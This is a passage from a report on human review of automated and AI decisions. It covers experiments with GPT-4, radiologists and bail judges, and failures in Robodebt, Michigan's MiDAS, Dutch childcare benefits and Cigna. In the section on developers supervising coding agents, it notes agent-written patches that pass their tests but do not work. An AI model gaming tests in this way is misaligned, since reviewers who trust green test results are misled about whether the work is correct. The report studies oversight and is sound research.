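These figures let us estimate *h* and *f*. The model's initial answer was wrong on one question per participant, or 192 questions, and participants reached the right answer on 72 of them, so *h* was about 38%. Their overall score implies that they went wrong on about 18% of the questions the model had answered correctly. With an *f* that high, they needed to fix more than half of the model's errors to break even. The 38% also overstates how well they corrected the model, because in 20 of the 72 cases it gave the right answer when the participant asked again. In 40 cases participants did something closer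 to oversight, by noticing a contradiction in the model's responses or piecing together the answer from them.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference too small to rule out chance. They did better specifically on questions the model got wrong.

Haste and low pay do not seem to explain why reviewers miss the model's errors. In the second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each over several weeks, paid them $17.50 a question, and asked for about 20 minutes of online research on each. The freelancers saw an answer and an argument from GPT-4, whose answers were again right 75% of the time. Their own final answers were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they also received a list of AI-written suggestions for what to check. A later group, promised an extra $15 for correct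 answers, also did no better than the model. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

These reviewers had twenty minutes, ten times as long as Pritchard's officer has, but they knew almost nothing about their subjects, whereas the officer knows the points table. This difference in knowledge probably matters more than the time. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more hopeful results, and concluded that its reviewers had likely done well partly because they had knowledge the model lacked. This advantage shrinks as models learn more.

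### Counting the same evidence twice

Experts can make a different kind of mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) paid 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. For some readings, the radiologists saw only the X-ray. For others, they also saw an AI's probabilities for various conditions, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy by how closely the readings matched the pooled opinion of five senior specialists.

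In one study, an AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, while seeing the patient's clinical history did. The radiologists moved their own estimates towards the AI's predictions. This improved their readings when the AI's confidence was very high and worsened them when the AI was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the prediction as an independent second opinion, although it was based on the same image they had read.

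Suppose a disease is as likely as not before anyone looks, and a shadow on the X-ray makes it three times as likely to be present as absent. The radiologist puts the odds at 3 to 1, and the AI gives the same odds based on the same shadow. The probability of disease is still 75%, because there is only one piece of evidence. If she multiplies the two odds as though they were separate evidence, she gets 9 to 1, or 90%. Double counting of this kind can make good advice harmful, whereas Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting the AI, on its own, would still leave its advice helpful.

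Pritchard's officer could make the same mistake. She sees a score of four, reads the clinic note from a good week and feels more certain, even though the score came from that note. She needs the hospital letter because, like the radiologists' clinical history, it contains information the machine has not already used.

In a discussion summarised in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Alex Moehring concluded that a slightly less accurate AI may help a person more if it relies on information the person does not have. With current tools, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. They also find that many more cases should go to radiologists with AI predictions if radiologists learned to combine those predictions properly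 with their own information.

The AI was an image classifier published in 2019 that could not read a clinical history. A current model that can read one would reduce the radiologist's advantage, but would not eliminate it as long as some pages arrive upside down.

### Reviewers with preferences of their own

Lawmakers often want human review as a protection against discrimination, but reviewers may introduce discrimination themselves. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe a large experiment they ran for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. First, 528 members of the public did timed sums and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money, which gave the researchers real performance to predict. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in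 Germany and Italy each saw 12 pairs of these people as applicants and chose one from each pair, earning more if they chose well.

About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" system that used both, and it favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

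The warning made no visible difference. Participants followed both systems to the same limited extent. Even when a system clearly recommended one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the recommendations. Without a system's recommendations, the professionals had tended to favour women. That tendency disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic one. The generic system also shifted choices against Italian applicants, while the fair system did not remove bias by nationality.

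Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. By resisting the systems' advice, the reviewers lost most of the benefit of the systems' accuracy, and they still failed to keep out the discrimination. The 13 participants interviewed later said they would put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

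Preparing reviewers may reduce their bias a little. In a University of Washington hiring experiment reported in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, bias was 13% lower when participants first took a test meant to reveal their own unconscious associations.

### What thirty trials cannot show

People get better at judging a colleague by working with them and seeing the results. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers analysed by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that participants had hardly any chance to learn about the AI in this way. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right.

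Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions the combination tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and without feedback slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure clearly differs from zero. The gap was wider where the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Berger and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps mainly once a person has been able to learn how far to trust it, which might be why Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall benefit from explanations.

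This result is encouraging, but the evidence for it is limited. The figure of 0.30 is based on only 24 results, and none of the experiments randomly assigned feedback, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the others in some other way that affected the outcome.

Laboratory tasks also differ from office work in ways that could make reviewers look better or worse than they would be in practice. Participants have no backlog and no manager who discourages overrides, as some managers in the Polish employment service did, which probably makes them look better than real reviewers. A high error rate probably has the same effect, because someone who sees one wrong answer in four has more reason to stay alert than an officer checking a good system. But hardly any experiment allows for what a caseworker with ten years' experience can do, such as recognise a fluctuating illness at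 once or phone the claimant.

The experiments also need tasks with a known right answer, which excludes many of the cases where people most want a human to decide. The machines they tested are old (GPT-4 dates from 2023). Newer models make fewer errors, so a reviewer must judge more accurately when to overrule them in order to improve the results. It is less clear whether the remaining errors are harder to spot, since a newer model may also be better at indicating when it is unsure.

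### Judges who override the algorithm

Court records make up for some of these gaps, because the judges are experienced and the consequences are real. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain, which they could override for any reason. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

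A judge may override the algorithm only because she wants to release more people than its designers did, a policy difference that doesn't measure her skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed a court date or faced a new arrest.

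As in the bail research by Kleinberg and colleagues, there is no record of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the judges saw similar groups of defendants. If a lenient judge releases nearly everyone below a certain score, their behaviour shows how defendants with such scores generally behave when released. Angelova and colleagues used such judges to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had made the decisions.

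On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random overrides would have. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges had similar experience and political affiliations to the other judges, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. An agency's override rate is therefore a poor indicator of how good its reviewers are.

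The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm left out. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone had committed a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more unconnected, low-risk defendants.

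The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually took less than five minutes. Most of the useful extra information was already in writing, like Pritchard's letter, so the judges didn't need a long conversation with the defendant.

Bail judges also get poor feedback. They can find out when someone they released commits a crime, but never whether someone they detained would have committed one. They may therefore learn less from experience than one would expect, which fits Berger and colleagues' argument about learning.

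The study covers one city. Its measure suits bail because the law there gave judges a single aim, to release most people while keeping misconduct low. Judges were not allowed to release someone out of mercy, so the figures cannot show whether people are better than machines at deciding when to be merciful. Benefits decisions have no later event, like a missed court date, to show who was right, so an agency would have to carefully re-examine a sample of files instead.

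Recommendations can also change judges' decisions for reasons other than the evidence they provide. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. The results are consistent with recommendations changing what a judge risks by making a decision. For instance, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the release goes badly.

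More public scrutiny does not seem to make reviewers better at correcting the machine's errors. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the pressure to follow the algorithm did not improve the judges' decisions.

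### The price of attention

Gérard Cachon, in the discussion summarised by Wharton Human AI Research, argued that as a system makes fewer errors, it becomes more expensive to pay reviewers to check its decisions carefully. Suppose a thorough check takes effort that an officer values at £2, and always reveals an error if there is one. To make checking worthwhile, she would need a bonus of £40 for each error found if one decision in 20 is wrong, and £400 if one in 200 is wrong. Few agencies would pay £400, so they rely on officers' conscientiousness, which fades after several hundred correct letters.

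Bonuses for finding errors also carry a risk that follows from the accuracy condition. They give an officer a reason to see errors where there are none, which raises *f*. The agency would have to check her corrections before paying for them.

Developers face this problem every day when they use software agents, programs that plan and carry out coding work on their own. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use them. The developers set limits before giving an agent a task, worked out a plan with it, watched it while it ran and reviewed the result. They found agent-written code hard to review, and some coped by treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct.

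This shortcut is understandable but risky. Other researchers have documented agent-written patches that pass their tests but do not work. If the agent also wrote the tests, the same misunderstanding of the task can cause errors in both the patch and the tests. An officer who sees a green tick next to "all documents processed" would be in a similar position, because the tick would not show that the scanner had processed Pritchard's letter upside down.

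Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, and interviews can't measure how many errors any of these practices catch. The interviews are mainly of interest because so much of the work came before there was anything to review. Limits and plans reduce *e*, the number of errors the agent makes, so less depends on someone noticing them later.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they used what they had learned about the AI's weaknesses to look for points it had wrongly awarded, or when they concentrated on students near a grade boundary.

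### What makes review work better

Reviewers improve decisions most reliably when they bring information of their own. Clinical history helped the radiologists, and the better bail judges used facts that the algorithm did not use. One way to protect this information is to have reviewers form a view before they see the machine's answer, then combine the two by a fixed rule. According to Berger and colleagues, statistically combining independent human and AI judgements has a well-documented record of beating either alone.

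*Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes research that supports this. Groups that combined several human diagnosticians with several AI models gave the most reliable diagnoses, because people and models tended to make different errors. The research used written case descriptions, not real patients. An independent first opinion also doesn't help if the person giving it knows nothing about the subject. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, participants gave their own answers first, but these were little better than guesses.

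Having a caseworker score every file blind would be expensive for an agency, since it saves none of the labour the machine was meant to save. The agency could do so for a sample of files, or for refusals only. In Pritchard's case, a caseworker who had reached eleven points before seeing the machine's four would at least ask why the scores differed.

Reviewers need time to catch errors, but time alone seems to help little. Two minutes is too short to find a letter in a long file, and even 20 minutes did not help people who lacked the knowledge to use them. An agency that gives its officers more time should make sure they spend it on the original documents, because otherwise they may only reread the evidence that produced the score.

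Feedback for caseworkers is hard to arrange because appeal results leave out people who are wrongly refused and never appeal. A caseworker who saw only those results would learn mainly about the errors that articulate claimants notice. A better source is a random sample of finished cases that a senior panel decides again from scratch, with the results sent to both the caseworker and the engineers.

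Reviewers trained on a system's known errors have a better idea of where to look. Cachon described knowing which tasks the AI handles reliably as a skill separate from checking or fixing its work. Pritchard's officers might be given a short list of known errors, such as misreading rotated pages and giving too much weight to the most recent clinic note. The list has to be revised whenever the vendor updates the model, or officers will look for errors the system no longer makes.

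An agency can also send reviewers only the cases where errors are common. Suppose a system is wrong in 500 of 10,000 claims, and 300 of those errors are among 1,000 claims that it marks as doubtful. If a reviewer checks only the doubtful claims and wrongly changes 3% of the correct decisions, she adds 21 errors, so she needs to fix more than 7% of the existing errors to reduce the total. If she reviewed every claim, she would need to fix more than 57%. The other 200 errors go unreviewed, however, and Pritchard's may well be among them. The experiments collected by Vaccaro and colleagues include only three that set in advance which parts of a task went to the person and which to the machine. Those three showed an average gain (*g* = 0.22), but with so few results it could easily be chance.

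An agency needs a lot of data to identify its best reviewers and give them the final say. Even with nearly 38,000 cases, Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm but could not reliably say which ones. Suppose an agency tests one officer on 500 correct decisions, and she wrongly changes 3% of them. Her true rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 4.5%. If the system errs 5% of the time, the share of its errors she must correct to offset the ones she introduces could then be anywhere from 29% to 86%. Testing 20 officers in the same way narrows the range for the group to roughly 51% to 63%. An agency can therefore find out whether review helps on average long before it can tell which officers' reviews help.

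## What went wrong in public systems with and without human reviewers

Experiments can measure how often reviewers catch errors, but not how an organisation behaves once a faulty system has reached hundreds of thousands of people. The best evidence on that comes from inquiries, audits and lawsuits, which show who could have stopped a failure and why they didn't. This evidence is one-sided because public inquiries are held only when a system fails, so it can't show how often automated decisions go wrong.

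Most of the systems in these records were much simpler than today's AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme divided one number by another, Michigan's fraud system followed fixed rules, and Poland's employment service added up points. Only the Dutch risk model learned from past cases. A current language model could read a payslip and might well detect that someone had worked for only half the year, so the error rates below don't show how a modern system would perform.

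The lessons that carry over from older systems to language models are mostly about matters outside the software. An agency still has to decide what happens when a claimant doesn't reply, whether staff may change a result, and who hears about errors. Faults in the older systems were easier to understand. Anyone who looked at Robodebt's central rule could see what was wrong with it, but a language model's fault may not come from any single rule.

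### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their payments depend on what they report. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government compared those reports with tax records that covered longer periods. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system divided a person's taxed income evenly across the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's earnings in each one, a method known as income averaging.

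Suppose a kitchen hand earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. His tax record shows A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight over the year. The system counts that A$500 as undeclared income in every fortnight he was on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), he appears to owe A$200 for each of those fortnights, or A$2,600 in total, when he actually owes nothing.

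Averaging gives the correct total income for the year but misstates when people earned it, unless their wage is steady. People with steady wages rarely need income support. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed departmental data for the Royal Commission into the scheme, found that almost nobody on these payments had a stable income. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he had warned about the method in 2017 and thought at the time that the government "can't possibly have done that".

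The recipient first had to explain any mismatch. If he failed to, the government treated the averaged figure as proof that he owed money, although a creditor would normally have to prove a debt. The scheme looked back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, so someone who received a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from a job that ended five years earlier. The government then collected the money from future benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

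Some people sent in their records. Officials had used payslips, bank statements and similar evidence to calculate the debts of about 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the later class action. The court thought their claims were weak because the information behind their debts was accurate. The agency could therefore calculate a debt properly with the right documents, but it used averaging when it didn't have them, so the people least able to find old paperwork were the most likely to receive a false debt.

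By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. Information Age reported that removing people from the process had let the government do in a week what used to take a year.

### Why Robodebt lasted four years

The Royal Commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the scheme's online phase, which began in 2016, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). A caseworker who phoned the kitchen hand would probably have learned about the lost job within a minute. Recipients who phoned the agency did not necessarily get help. The law blog barnoldlaw (2022) reproduces inquiry evidence from a witness who recalled staff saying that the computer had initiated the calls, that nobody could override them, and that staff could at most reduce the amount owed.

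Other people had the power to stop the whole scheme. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), the judge who approved the final settlement, records that the government kept averaging despite legal advice that it was unlawful and numerous tribunal rulings that rejected it. A recipient who won at the tribunal could escape a debt, but the agency kept applying the rule to everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing significant first-instance rulings and bringing them to senior officials' attention. It also wanted better ways for front-line staff to report problems to managers.

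Involving people did not stop Robodebt from averaging incomes. The scheme began with a manual phase in 2015 and brought more staff back in after the online phase, according to BTW Media, and averaging continued until November 2019. A caseworker told to average a year's income will produce the same false debt as a program. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, who also points out that Robodebt was not technically AI, summarises the commission's message as roughly that the scheme needed a human in the loop. But nobody with the authority to change the program's rules did so, and the commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described the automation as extremely rigid, with rules that stayed in place until a person changed them.

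For automated decisions, the commission recommended a clear route to review, a plain explanation that a computer is involved, published rules that outside experts can examine, and a body to monitor and audit the systems. None of its 57 recommendations would require a person to decide every case.

The false debts came to light because recipients complained, journalists reported their stories and lawyers took up their cases. The scheme was already under heavy criticism around Christmas 2016, when families were receiving debt notices, yet it ran for almost three more years. Lawyers filed the class action on 19 November 2019, the month the scheme ended.

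By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It promised to cancel the debts and refund the money. A first settlement in 2021 added A$112 million. The judge in that case thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence, and the claimants added an allegation of misfeasance in public office, meaning deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. The second settlement, approved in June 2026, adds A$475 million. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it, and the affair has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

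Refunds could not undo all the harm. Beach notes many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the new settlement compensates people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death.

### Fraud by default in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by claimants, describes how it worked. When the software found a mismatch between an employer's wage records and a claimant's reports, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants with online accounts had 10 days to respond, and those who used paper had 14. If someone didn't respond, the software classified them as having intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even when the claimant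 added that any mistake was unintentional.

Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS could not determine whether a claimant had any. It applied rules that treated failing to reply, or ticking the wrong box, as proof of intent. It then issued a notice and demanded repayment plus a penalty, which could be four times the alleged overpayment. If the claimant didn't pay, it took the money from their tax refunds and wages.

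The agency also averaged income. Employers reported wages by quarter, but entitlement depended on weekly earnings, so when weekly figures were missing, the agency spread the quarterly total evenly across the weeks. One claimant's file showed her earning exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks, with an overpayment of $362 every week. The agency charged her $4,706 plus a penalty of $18,824.

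People had ordinary reasons for not answering a questionnaire. Because MiDAS examined old claims, many claimants no longer received benefits and had stopped checking their accounts. Others had moved. The agency posted one woman's questionnaire to her old address and never sent it again after she provided her new one. Michigan's Auditor General found that many people never received notice of the accusation, as Michigan Public (2016) reported.

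Claimants could appeal through five successive stages, from asking the agency to reconsider up to the state courts, according to an appeals court ruling published as FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. But the first deadline was 30 days, and some people learned of the fraud finding only when the state took their tax refund. According to the Auditor General, only 8% of the fraud findings that went to appeal were upheld. Appeals could therefore correct errors, but the agency's later figures imply that claimants had challenged only about 7% of the fraud findings from this period.

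### Michigan's findings with and without an investigator

Michigan's MiDAS decided some cases by itself and passed others to an investigator, which allows a rare comparison of the two designs within one agency. In 2017 the state finished reviewing 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

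| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

A finding by the computer alone was almost twice as likely to be wrong. (The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, described in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).) In most reversed cases, the agency still thought the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. This difference mattered a great deal to claimants because the large penalties depended on the finding of fraud.

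The two groups may have differed from the start, since the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. The table also leaves out anyone an investigator cleared, because the state reviewed only findings of fraud. If investigators cleared many innocent people, they did more good than the table shows.

Even so, 44% is a terrible result for a process with a human step. The agency gave reasons in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published when it had reviewed 14,454 of the cases that involved staff and reversed 6,872 of them (47.5%). In 72% of the reversals, the finding rested on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The other reversals made up about 13% of the cases reviewed. Most of the errors therefore came from a rule that both the staff and the software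 applied. The agency now reversed such findings unless the employer could supply a weekly breakdown, so some of these claimants may have been working in the weeks in question.

Another 15% of the reversals came from contacting the claimant and obtaining new information. In a further 7.5%, the agency had received the relevant information after its original decision. Investigators could have avoided some of these errors by trying harder to reach people or waiting longer before deciding.

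The court's description of the staff's work helps explain the table. Employees who decided a case used the same rules as MiDAS, including the rule that silence meant fraud. They were in the loop in Baum and Laux's sense, because the case could not proceed until they acted, but they had little to decide. It was not always clear from the records whether an employee had been involved. In one claimant's case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings, but according to the log, an automated process completed the final steps within seconds, between eight in the evening and one in the morning.

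The agency's consultants, CSG, had recommended a different design, in which the software would only propose decisions and an examiner would review them. Federal rules also required civil servants to establish the facts and determine eligibility. But CSG's proposal was flawed too, because examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software but not to agree with it. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to make fraud findings because they thought them too punitive, though in hindsight that reluctance looks like a useful safeguard.

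Lawyers and advocates first suspected a fault when they noticed a jump in appeals against fraud findings, most of which succeeded, according to an article in the files of the Maryland General Assembly. The agency then faced a lawsuit, the Auditor General's reports and pressure from Sander Levin, a member of Congress. It switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Since then trained staff have decided every fraud case, contacting the claimant or employer if they need more information, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Michigan also passed a law banning fraud findings based solely on a mismatch identified by a computer.

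The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement in a separate class action (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) estimates that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and notes that they had waited nearly nine years. The lawsuit left many of them out because, as the Michigan Attorney General (2022) explains, the state's Supreme Court had limited it to people from whom the agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015.

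### A Dutch risk model that gave officials no reasons

In the Netherlands, officials made the childcare benefit decisions that ruined families. From 2013 the tax administration used a model to score applications, and officials checked those with the highest scores. For part of that time, one of the model's risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the data protection authority concluded in 2020 was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly, so they had no way to judge whether the score was justified.

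The model's errors affected who came under suspicion, but the worst harm came from what officials did next. If parents could not prove that they had paid a small part of their childcare costs, the tax administration demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Officials believed the law required this, and the country's highest administrative court supported that reading until October 2019. Even a perfectly accurate model would not have protected a family that had made a small mistake. In many cases officials on a fraud team, rather than the model, had singled out the family by choosing to investigate everyone who used a particular childminding agency.

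Several people could have stopped it. The court eventually decided that officials could have applied the rules less harshly, and it could have decided this earlier. In 2017 a senior lawyer inside the administration advised that it had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on the advice. The National Ombudsman also criticised how the group was treated that year.

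The full scale emerged because parents and their lawyer, two journalists and a few members of parliament persisted. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation.

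Human officials do not always show mercy. The officials here could read the families' letters and hear their explanations, but a strict reading of the law and a political campaign against fraud both pushed them to be harsh. Joan Pritchard's caseworker might be just as unhelpful if her agency believed that one missing document cancelled a whole claim.

### Polish clerks who almost never disagreed

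Poland's profiling of jobseekers had a smaller effect on each person. The EDPS gives it as an example of a system where overrides were allowed but rarely happened. A fixed formula placed each jobseeker in one of three categories, based on their characteristics and interview answers. People in the third category, whom the formula rated furthest from finding work, could get very little help. Clerks changed the category in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

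The formula's error rate is harder to determine than the error rates in Australia and Michigan, because no later event shows which category a jobseeker should have had. A low override rate is also weak evidence by itself, since clerks may rarely have overridden the formula because it was usually right. But the workloads and pressure from managers that the EDPS describes make that explanation less plausible.

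Jobseekers had no formal way to appeal against their category, and the authorities did not explain how the scoring worked. Panoptykon had to go to court to obtain the details. In 2018, in a case brought by Poland's human rights commissioner, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government had set up the profiling improperly because its basis had to be in an act of parliament. The government abolished the system the following year because of this legal defect, rather than because anyone had shown that the profiling put people in the wrong category.

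### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

The most extreme figures on hurried review come from Cigna, a private American health insurer. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the doctor's role is similar to that of the officer who signs Pritchard's refusal. ProPublica, which obtained internal documents, reported that Cigna's doctors used one system to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

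At that speed, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time. If the doctors had spent two minutes on each, as Pritchard's officer does, the reviews would have taken 10,000 hours, which is about 30 doctors working full time for the two months.

An algorithm looked for mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. Doctors then signed the denials in batches, according to Consumer Action's (2023) summary of the reporting. A former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* described submitting 50 denials in ten seconds. The doctors did not have to open the patient's file, so they probably didn't read most of these claims at all.

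Nobody has published how many of the denials were wrong. Checking a diagnosis against a list may often give the right answer, and a doctor who read the file might have reached the same one. The known error is that Cigna presented decisions as medical judgements when, according to these accounts, no doctor had exercised any medical judgement.

The doctors had the formal power to stop any denial, but little reason to use it. Debbie Day, a former medical director, said that Cigna tracked how quickly doctors worked and that speed influenced raises and bonuses, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. A later ProPublica article, republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, reports that doctors also had a four-minute target for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. Day recalled colleagues objecting that they could not review such cases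 well in that time.

Patients were unlikely to expose the practice by appealing. The tests typically cost a few hundred dollars, and former employees said Cigna knew many people would pay the bill rather than appeal. The practice came to light when former employees spoke to journalists, who also obtained internal documents. Cigna disputes much of this account. It has denied that the algorithm rejected claims without review, and said that the system was meant to speed up the approval of routine claims and that its scores did not track individual doctors.

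### Failure modes by design

The table groups the failures by the designs in which they appeared. It counts Michigan twice, because the agency used both designs at once.

| Failure | Where it happened | Design |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong rule produces the same error in thousands of cases | Robodebt, MiDAS, Michigan's investigators, Dutch repayment demands | Both; automation spreads it fastest |
| The agency treats silence or missing papers as proof | Robodebt, MiDAS, Michigan's investigators, Dutch repayment demands | Both |
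| Few people challenge the result, because they don't know about it, can't appeal or find it too much trouble | MiDAS, Poland, Cigna | Both |
| Leaders ignore warnings from lawyers, tribunals or staff | Robodebt, Dutch tax administration | Both |
| No one handling the case can hear an explanation and change the result | Robodebt's online phase, MiDAS | Automated |
| Reviewers approve results without examining them | Cigna | Human-final |
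| Workloads or speed targets leave too little time to think | Poland, Cigna | Human-final |
| Reviewers don't know why the system flagged a case | Dutch risk model | Human-final |
| Managers or binding rules prevent reviewers from departing from the result | Poland, Michigan's investigators | Human-final |

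## What happened when Albania and the UAE brought AI into the cabinet

The systems behind these failures worked inside single agencies. Albania and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have since brought AI into the cabinet, so they are the best available evidence of how far a government will go in letting software decide at the centre of government. Albania's prime minister announced an AI "minister" that would award every public contract. The UAE gave its ministers an AI adviser and issued a law on how the agencies below them may use AI.

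### What Edi Rama promised

Albania launched Diella in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online service portal. By September it had helped issue 36,600 digital documents and provided nearly 1,000 services, according to official figures in Dawn (2025). None of that work involved choosing between competing companies.

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI bot, as a member of his new cabinet. It would manage and award all the tenders in which the government hires private companies, and would make them "100% free of corruption", according to Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025). The reasoning was that nobody can bribe a program. CADE's *Albania names first AI-generated minister to fight corruption* describes a gradual handover of these decisions from ministries to the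 AI.

Rama was trying to solve a real problem. Tenders had caused repeated scandals, and the mayor of Tirana was in pretrial detention on suspicion of corruption in awarding contracts. But the government gave no details of who would oversee Diella or how it would prevent manipulation. One Facebook user quoted by Reuters predicted an accountability gap: "Stealing will continue and Diella will be blamed."

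A week later, parliament watched a video in which Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional costume, said it was "not here to replace people, but to help them". Dawn's *'Minister' generated by AI addresses Albania's legislature* (2025) reports that it was unclear who had written the speech. Within eight days, the public had heard both that Diella would take all decisions on tenders and that it would only help the people who took them.

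### What the decrees conferred

President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama prime minister by decree on 12 September and the rest of the cabinet by a second decree three days later. Article 2 of the first decree also gave Rama a "specific function", as the Presidency put it in Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?* Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* described the result as 16 ministries and a virtual one, with the prime minister directly responsible.

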